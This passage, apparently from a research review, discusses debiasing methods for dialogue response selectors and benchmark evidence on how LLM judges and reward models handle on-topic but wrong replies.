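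Han, Hong and colleagues did not test the selector on copied turns or hand-written wrong replies, so it is unknown how much the third class helps against on-topic candidates. The large gain on E-commerce is encouraging, but they did not break it down by task. The selector might also do well on copied turns simply by rejecting exact copies. On Ubuntu, about three in ten of the "same conversation" turns would be among the three turns already in the network's input, so it could learn to do this without learning much else about coherence.

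### Discounting shared words

Han and colleagues, who built the Korean tests, tried several debiasing methods and found that DRiFt worked best. This method, introduced in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019), first trains a small model that receives only the suspect cue. It then freezes the small model and adds its outputs to the main model's during the main model's training. At test time it discards the small model.

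In the Korean selector, the small model has a single layer, and its only inputs are the candidate's four Jaccard similarities to the context and the last turn. If p_b is the small model's probability for a label and p_d the main model's, adding their outputs gives the combined probability

p_a(y) = p_b(y) p_d(y) / Σ p_b(l) p_d(l),

where the sum runs over the two labels, right and wrong. The loss is −log p_a(y), which expands to

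−log p_b(y) − log p_d(y) + log Σ p_b(l) p_d(l).

The first term is constant because the small model no longer changes. The second is the ordinary loss. The third grows when the two models' predictions agree, so the main model reduces the loss less by repeating what overlap already predicts.

Suppose that a candidate shares many words with the context and the small model gives it a probability of 0.9 of being right. Early in training, the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability is

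(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The gradient on the main model's score is the gap between this probability and the label. If the reply is wrong, the gap is 0.9, and if it is right, the gap is only 0.1. Without debiasing it would be 0.5 either way. The correction works in the other direction for replies that share few words:

| Reply | Small model | Gradient with DRiFt | Gradient without |
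|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, many shared words | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Right, many shared words | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Right, few shared words | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, few shared words | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The selector therefore learns most from the traveller's counter-offer, when it appears as a negative, and from "Yes please, that would help". If the small model assigns 0.5 to a reply, the gradient for that reply is the same as in ordinary training.

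He and colleagues tested the method on HANS, the inference test in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Their small model used overlap features, including Jaccard similarity. For the simplest overlap items, BERT's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the "not entailed" label rose from 7.8 to 70.9 out of 100. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. Simply deleting the training examples that the small model got right gave an accuracy of only 51.7%.

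Discounting overlap may not account for all of the gain on HANS. When the small model saw only the second sentence, and so could not measure overlap, the F1 score on the same items rose even higher, to 79.8. The overlap features did better on the other two groups. Where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, as in "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced", they raised the score from 0.4 to 41.2, compared with 23.7 for the model that saw only the second sentence. He and colleagues also trained the debiased BERT for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for four, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of debiasing.

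### Results on the Korean tests

Han and colleagues combined DRiFt with the three turn-order tasks by using its loss for the selection part of the training. The table gives precision at 1, averaged over ten training runs:

| Training | Random negatives | Hand-written errors | Retrieved candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.4% | 39.4% | 36.2% |
| DRiFt | 85.4% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Turn-order tasks | 87.5% | 42.9% | 38.8% |
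| Both | 87.0% | 47.2% | 40.4% |
| Blind pick | 10% | 50% | 44% |

Together, the two repairs raised the selector's score by 7.8 points on the hand-written errors and 4.2 on the retrieved candidates, without lowering it against random negatives. The selector still scored slightly below chance on both harder tests.

DRiFt alone had no clear effect on the retrieved candidates, since its gain of 0.3 points is smaller than the usual difference between training runs. Adding it to the turn-order tasks gained 1.6 points, well above that difference. Han and colleagues conclude that the two repairs reinforce each other. This seems true for the retrieved candidates, but on the hand-written errors the joint gain is almost exactly the sum of the separate gains of 4.1 and 3.5 points.

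The gains also differ greatly by type of error:

| Type of error | Baseline | DRiFt | Turn-order tasks | Both | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 12.9% | 26.2% | 26.2% | 40.0% | 27.1 |
| Subject–object | 55.0% | 56.2% | 61.2% | 63.9% | 8.9 |
| Tense | 41.8% | 43.0% | 45.3% | 46.9% | 5.1 |
| Negation | 36.1% | 40.6% | 34.5% | 38.5% | 2.4 |
| Lexical contradiction | 41.1% | 43.9% | 41.6% | 43.3% | 2.2 |
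| Topic | 50.7% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 2.1 |
| Interrogative word | 46.1% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 45.9% | −0.2 |

Repetition makes up less than a fifth of the cases but accounts for about five points of the 7.8-point gain. When those cases are excluded, the score rises only from 45.2% to 48.8%. The repairs therefore helped most with an error that a simple filter could already prevent.

The gain on subject–object errors is more interesting, because no filter would catch them. Most of it came from the turn-order tasks. Deciding where a turn belongs may require the model to keep track of who is speaking, which it must also do to avoid these errors. Han and colleagues suggest that to avoid questions about something already clear, the selector would have to work out who, what, when, where, why and how from the conversation, and neither repair teaches it to do that.

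### Limits of reweighting

DRiFt can only change how much a selector learns from the examples it has. If the small model detected topic perfectly in the invented corpus with 100 topics, the main model would no longer gain anything by learning topic, but learning the sign of coherence would still reduce the average loss by only 0.0027. This is because just one on-topic pair in 91 is a negative. MultiNLI suits debiasing better because about one in nine of its examples with complete overlap contradicts the overlap rule.

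The kind of on-topic negatives may matter more than the number. A million pairs from the invented corpus would contain about 5,000 of them, and Sai and colleagues improved their scorer with only 500. But those 500 were hand-written near misses, whereas a random turn about trains will almost never have the traveller offering the friend a lift. Giving existing examples extra weight cannot make up for missing ones. He and colleagues showed this in an extreme case, where they added a word to every training example that revealed its label. The small model then predicted every label perfectly, so the main model's gradient was zero and it learned nothing. They conclude that correcting such a bias requires new or altered data.

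A second limit is that overlap is a poor measure of topic. Han and colleagues assumed that their four similarities would capture both keyword and topic bias. But the wrong reply "Railways fascinate me" is on topic and shares no words with the conversation about the lift. The small model would give it a low probability, say 0.1, and the early gradient would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The selector would therefore learn less from this on-topic negative when debiased by overlap than in ordinary training.

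Removing one cue can also leave a model more dependent on another. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures in which the background, a watermark or both correlated with the label. Background was the stronger shortcut. Classifiers trained with both cues did better on altered images than those trained with background alone, so removing the watermark would have worsened performance. Zhao and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever researchers remove a shortcut without knowing which one is strongest. In a response selector, keyword overlap could be the weaker cue and topic the stronger.

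A small model that captured topic better would also have drawbacks. With a perfect topic detector in the invented corpus, the main model would ideally give 0.75 to an on-topic reply with the sign of coherence, 0.25 to one without it and 0.5 to any off-topic reply. It would therefore rank a remark about printers above the incoherent counter-offer. That might not matter after a search has removed most off-topic candidates, but a selector that scores a whole database would need to take topic into account again. He and colleagues saw a similar problem when their small model used all the words of both sentences. On MultiNLI, the accuracy of a simple network that ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, although BERT lost only 2.4 points.

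### Debiasing since 2025

Recent work has tried to avoid naming the cue in advance. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, argue that reweighting mostly changes a network's final layer and leaves the shortcut in the vectors beneath it. Their method, InterpoLL, first trains a small network on the whole task and treats the examples it gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcuts. While the main network trains on an ordinary example x, the method blends in an exception x′ with the same label:

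z = (1 − λ) f(x) + λ f(x′).

Here f is the network's vector for an example, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Blending weakens the shortcut without changing the label. In response selection, this would mean blending a correct reply that shares many words with the conversation with a correct one that shares few.

Korakakis and colleagues compared it with product of experts, which multiplies the probabilities of two models as DRiFt does. QQP contains pairs of questions that may or may not ask the same thing:

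| Training of BERT | MultiNLI, usual test | MultiNLI, out-of-distribution | QQP, usual test | QQP, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 90.2% | 33.8% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 89.8% | 56.9% |

InterpoLL gained more on the hard tests and lost less on the usual ones. It still depends on finding exceptions in the training data, so a response selector trained with it would rely on the same few on-topic negatives. None of the datasets in the experiments consists of conversations.

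*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for cues automatically. A language model proposes patterns, each written as a short program that detects the pattern in a text. The researchers keep the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate samples of the data. Another language model then edits texts to remove each pattern without changing the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, they take this as evidence that the classifier uses the pattern. For BERT trained on MultiNLI, nine of ten patterns passed this last step, and for RoBERTa six did. Retraining the final layer on examples balanced for these patterns raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points.

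Balancing cuts every group of examples to the size of the smallest, which in a selector's training data would be the on-topic negatives. Searching for patterns may be more useful for dialogue because it could also find cues nobody thought to measure, such as length or an annotator's style. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search on RewardBench2, a dataset for testing models that score chatbot replies. They found patterns associated with the preferred replies but did not test whether any scoring model relies on them.

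## Large language models as rankers and judges of replies

A large language model learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and usually then learns to follow instructions. Such models now do much of a response selector's work. A prompt can ask a model to choose the best of several candidate replies to a conversation, or to grade a chatbot's reply. A reward model, usually built from a language model, gives each answer a score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for these scores. Developers train other models to earn high scores, and they also use the scores for best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N sampling is therefore a form of response selection in which the candidates are newly written.

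### What each kind of training rewards

None of these uses needs random negatives. A language model learns from true text alone, by reducing −log p(r|c), where r is the text that actually followed the context c. If t is the reply's topic, this loss splits into two parts:

−log p(r|c) = −log p(t|c) − log p(r|t,c).

In the invented corpus with 100 topics, using the context to predict the topic cuts a language model's loss by 3.8 nats per reply. Learning the sign of coherence cuts it by a further 0.9 × (0.75 log 3 − 0.25 log 3), or about 0.49 nats. This is about an eighth of the gain from topic, compared with less than 1/180 for a selector with random negatives. The share is larger because a language model has to predict which of the many on-topic replies comes next, while a selector only has to tell the true reply from an unrelated one.

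A stronger incentive does not guarantee that a model learns coherence. The small dialogue models that Sankar and colleagues tested on scrambled input in 2019 were also trained only on true replies, and one of them made little use of word order. Large models train on far more data. If Marty and colleagues' account of learning as compression is right, this should make complicated cues more worth learning.

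Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. As Malik and colleagues explain, the usual loss for a pair is

log(1 + exp[s(x, y₋) − s(x, y₊)]),

where x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one and s the reward model's score. Only the difference between the two scores counts. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the model gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of being the better one. Adding five points to both for staying on topic would leave that at 73%.

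When both answers are on topic, learning to match topics therefore does not reduce a reward model's loss. In the invented corpus, if the preferred answers were true replies and the rejected ones were random turns on the same topic, learning the sign of coherence would cut the loss from 0.69 to 0.46. But learning any other feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones, such as length or a confident tone, would also cut the loss. Such training data also contains few good answers to the wrong request, because people and programs normally write both answers for the same prompt.

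This suggests that a language model should seldom mistake a reply that merely stays on topic for a good one. A reward model should gain little by favouring topic matching, but it might score the more polished of two answers higher even if that answer misses the point.

### On-topic wrong replies in dialogue

*DRE* (2025) has the most direct test of keyword shortcuts in large language models. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 labelled replies from DailyDialog++, a dataset whose annotators wrote wrong replies that reuse words from the context. The table also includes two smaller models for comparison. DEB, from 2020, was trained on random negatives, and the DistilBERT model was trained on the on-topic negatives from DailyDialog++.

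| Model | Good replies accepted | On-topic wrong replies rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | 87.9% | 45.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 91.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.6% | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.8% | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.4% | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| DistilBERT | 91.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |

DEB accepted more than half of the on-topic wrong replies, while GPT-4 accepted fewer than 3%. The language models mostly made the opposite mistake, rejecting about a fifth of the good replies (two-fifths for GPT-3.5).

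Part of the difference is strictness, since a model that rejects more replies of every kind will also reject more wrong ones. A higher cut-off would have improved DEB's rejection rate too. But strictness cannot explain the whole lead of the three better language models, because they scored only about seven points lower than DEB on good replies and about 50 points higher on wrong ones. Overall, they still did slightly worse than the DistilBERT model, which has only 66 million parameters, and worse than the 92.65% that DEB reached after training on both kinds of negatives.

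*DRE* attributes the models' rejection of good replies to the variety of sensible things one can say in a conversation. Low overlap with the conversation could also contribute, if the models reject good replies that don't mention the subject, such as "Watch me do it." Comparing overlap in the accepted and rejected good replies would test this.

*Emphasising Structured Information* found that, in grading a set of on-topic but wrong replies, evaluators based on language models agreed with human judgements better overall than the other existing metrics it tested.

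Neither work shows how often current models make these mistakes, since the newest of the four language models is from 2024. Neither work uses MuTual, which tests whether models can choose replies that require reasoning. A high score on MuTual would need to be compared with the same model's score without the conversation, because RoBERTa could answer many of the items that way.

### Whether the models had seen the test

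DailyDialog++ has been public since 2020, so its replies and labels could have been in the language models' training data. Memorization does not explain the pattern of errors well, because a model that remembered the labels should have recognized the good replies as well as the wrong ones. But a model might have learned what this dataset's wrong replies sound like without remembering any particular one, which is harder to rule out.

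A model might not even need to have seen the test conversations in training, because the annotators' wrong replies can be odd enough to reject in any conversation. Running the same models on the replies without their contexts would show how much they can tell from the wording alone. Newly written conversations would rule out memorization, but odd wording could still help the models unless the wrong replies were also natural sentences that fit another conversation.

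### A fluent reply about the wrong country

*DRE* includes an example in which a language model scores an incoherent reply almost as highly as a coherent one. The question is "How was your weekend trip to Paris?" One reply mentions the Eiffel Tower and French food, and the other says that the Great Wall was breathtaking and the Chinese food delicious. The language model alone gave them 4.5 and 4.3 out of 5. With help from the trained DistilBERT model, the scores were 4.8 and 1.2.

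The example was chosen to show the method's benefit, so it is not evidence of how common such errors are. The scoring prompt printed in the paper may also have contributed to the error. It combines naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness into one overall mark, and defines coherence as how well-structured, logical and meaningful the reply is. Only groundedness refers to the conversation, so a lively reply about China could do well on the other three.

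The prompt also had a large effect in the main experiment. Three people rated 600 replies to DailyDialog++ contexts, and the researchers compared these ratings with language models' scores. GPT-3.5's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.447 with the human ratings under one published prompting method and 0.632 under another. A trained selector doesn't have this problem, because training fixes what its score means.

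### A good answer to a different request

Outside dialogue, the closest equivalent of an on-topic negative is an answer to a similar but different request. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) used such answers as the negatives in Neighbor, a 134-item set in their LLMBar benchmark. Each item has one instruction and two answers but no conversation history. Guessing would be right half the time.

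To find the wrong answer for an instruction I, they searched the same dataset for a neighbouring instruction:

I′ = the instruction most similar to I among those with similarity below ε.

Similarity is the cosine between the two instructions' vectors, and the threshold ε excludes instructions that ask for the same thing. For example, if the instruction I is "Write a note thanking a friend for a lift to the station", I′ might be "Write a note asking a friend for a lift to the station". The dataset's answer to I′ is then used as the wrong answer to I.

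Zeng and colleagues then made the choice harder. They had a fairly weak model write the right answer and took the wrong one from a stronger model or a person, so the wrong answer tended to be more polished. They also ran four judges based on ChatGPT on each pair, in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. They checked the remaining pairs by hand.

| Judge | Accuracy on Neighbor |
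|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked only for its preference | 64.2% |
| GPT-4, with general rules for judging | 78.7% |
| GPT-4, with rules, its own criteria and its own answer for reference | 85.4% |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 38.1% |
| SteamSHP, a model trained to predict preferences | 23.1% |
| Reward model trained on language models' preferences | 17.9% |

GPT-4 improved by 14.5 points when the prompt included rules such as prioritizing whether the answer carries out the instruction. It could evidently recognize many of the mismatches but gave them too little weight without such rules. Two experts who had not written the items agreed on 95% of a 60-item sample from LLMBar's four adversarial parts, which include Neighbor, so unclear items cannot explain much of the gap.

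The three preference-trained models did much worse than guessing, so they must have systematically favoured some feature of the wrong answers. Polish is a better explanation than topic matching, which was probably not the cause. The right answer was written for the instruction itself and the wrong one for its neighbour, so topic matching should, if anything, favour the right answer. Learning from preference pairs could also produce a shortcut based on polish. The filter may have exaggerated the effect by keeping pairs that ChatGPT had judged wrongly, which would lower the score of any model with similar preferences.

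If a judge that used only word overlap scored well above 50% on Neighbor, these models' failures could not come from counting shared words. Having the same writer produce both answers would show how much of the effect comes from polish.

### Newer judges and reward models

Judges can still do badly on these tests. *VERA* (2026) reports results for judges built from two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and trained on earlier judgements and human preferences. With the better of two standard training methods, the smaller model averaged 59.6% across LLMBar's four adversarial parts and the larger averaged 57.1%. *VERA*'s own method looks for signs of a wrong verdict in a judge's internal activity and uses them to choose what to emphasize in further training. It raised the averages to 65.0% and 70.2%. Scores on Neighbor alone could be higher or lower.

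Malik and colleagues included a larger test of the same general kind, called Focus, as one of the six parts of RewardBench 2. They had a language model make small changes to real users' prompts, so that answers to the altered prompts would be off topic or otherwise miss the original request. Each of the 495 items has one answer to the original prompt and three answers to altered prompts, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

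| Model | Score on Focus | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model | 98.4% | Malik and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | Malik and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.6% | Yue and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2% | Malik and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | Malik and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | Yue and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | *VERA*, from published results |
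| GPT-4o | 72.9% | *VERA*, from published results |

The DeepSeek and Qwen scores come from *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the models on all but 100 items. The researchers also had a language model write reusable guidance for judges from those 100 items. With this guidance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 92.3% and Qwen3-8B 80.5%, so instructions still affect scores, though less than they did for GPT-4 on Neighbor.

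A reward model with eight billion parameters scored higher than any of the general-purpose models, which seems to contradict the LLMBar results, but the tests differ as well as the models. Focus does not filter out items that judges find easy, and if its right and wrong answers are equally well written, a judge's preference for polished writing would not lower its score. The results for the Qwen3 judges in *VERA* support this explanation. When trained with the two standard methods, these judges picked the right answer out of four on Focus 77% to 81% of the time, but did little better than chance when choosing between two answers on LLMBar's adversarial parts. Even the same judge's accuracy evidently depends a great deal on how the wrong answers were made.

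Focus may also be easier than it looks. Its wrong answers come from a particular way of prompting, which could leave traces in their style that a reward model might recognize without comparing the answer with the request. Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but not every item. Scoring the four answers without the request would reveal any such traces.

General ability does not seem to explain the ranking either. Claude Opus 4 scored below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 84.1%. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each model, one asking for the best of the four answers and one asking for a separate rating of each, and reported the better result.

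Contamination is less of a concern for the 2025 scores on RewardBench 2 than for DailyDialog++. About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts were previously unreleased questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used tests. This protection is weaker for models trained after the benchmark became public. None of these works tested the leading models of autumn 2026.

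Improving a judge on one test can also make it worse on another. *VERA*'s method raised Qwen3-8B's score on Focus from 76.9% to 84.5%, but lowered its score on RewardBench 2's safety questions from 81.4% to 50.4%. The researchers then trained the judge on 300 RewardBench 2 items that the method had picked from a pool covering all six parts of the benchmark. This raised its score on held-out safety questions from 49.6% to 86.9%, but slightly lowered its agreement with human preferences.

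### Reasoning before the verdict

A selector gives its score in one step, but a language model can write out its reasons first. This did not help GPT-4 on Neighbor in 2023. With the rules in the prompt, it scored 78.7% when it gave only a verdict and 75.0% when it reasoned briefly first, a difference of about five items. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning was often further biased towards the more polished answer.

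Models with a built-in reasoning mode have done better. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models with this mode on and off, showing every pair of answers in both orders. One of their tests was Chat Hard, a section of *RewardBench* (2024) that combines LLMBar items with pairs from another benchmark whose answers had received similar ratings. Guessing would be 50% accurate:

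| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1% | 78.8% |

Reasoning greatly helped the two larger models but barely helped the smallest. For the 4B model, it increased computation by a factor of 1.9. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt instead of using reasoning increased computation by a factor of 7.2 and raised accuracy only to 69.4%.

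Jayarao and colleagues also had another model make the wrong answers longer. On Chat Hard, the 4B model then kept its original verdict 59.5% of the time without reasoning and 71.9% with it. Reasoning reduced the influence of length but did not remove it. Because Chat Hard mixes sources, it is impossible to say how much of the overall gain came from answers to a different request.

A judge that compares two answers in one prompt may choose differently when the answers swap places. Selectors do not have this fault because they score each candidate separately. On Neighbor, GPT-4 with the plain prompt gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.6% of the pairs. Falcon, a large open model, did so for only 12% of LLMBar pairs when asked to reason first, so it mostly chose by position.

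### Altered replies and echoed prompts

Controlled changes to a reply can show what a judge responds to. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) tests language models as dialogue evaluators on Khalid and Lee's altered conversations. *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (Zhou, Farag and Vlachos, 2024) summarizes earlier studies as showing that language models perform inconsistently on dialogues altered to make them worse. This inconsistency alone does not show that the models prefer replies that share words with the conversation, because a judge that detected contradictions but not swapped names would also be inconsistent.

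Reward-model benchmarks have focused on style. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether reward models detect small content errors and whether better presentation affects their scores. The two answers it compares respond to the same query, so it provides little evidence about topic matching.

This evidence does not settle whether reward models favour answers that echo the prompt. A direct test would make two versions of a poor answer, one with an added sentence built from the prompt's words and one with an equally long sentence built from another prompt's words, and compare their scores with the original's. If only the prompt's words raised the score, the reward model would be responding to overlap and not to length. The same test would work for language models that judge whether a document answers a search query, with the query's words added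 to an irrelevant document.

For dialogue, the added words should come from an earlier turn that is no longer relevant, like the one about coupons in the conversation about nut clips. This is because repeating the latest question can be a natural way to begin an answer, so a judge that rewards it may not be making a mistake.
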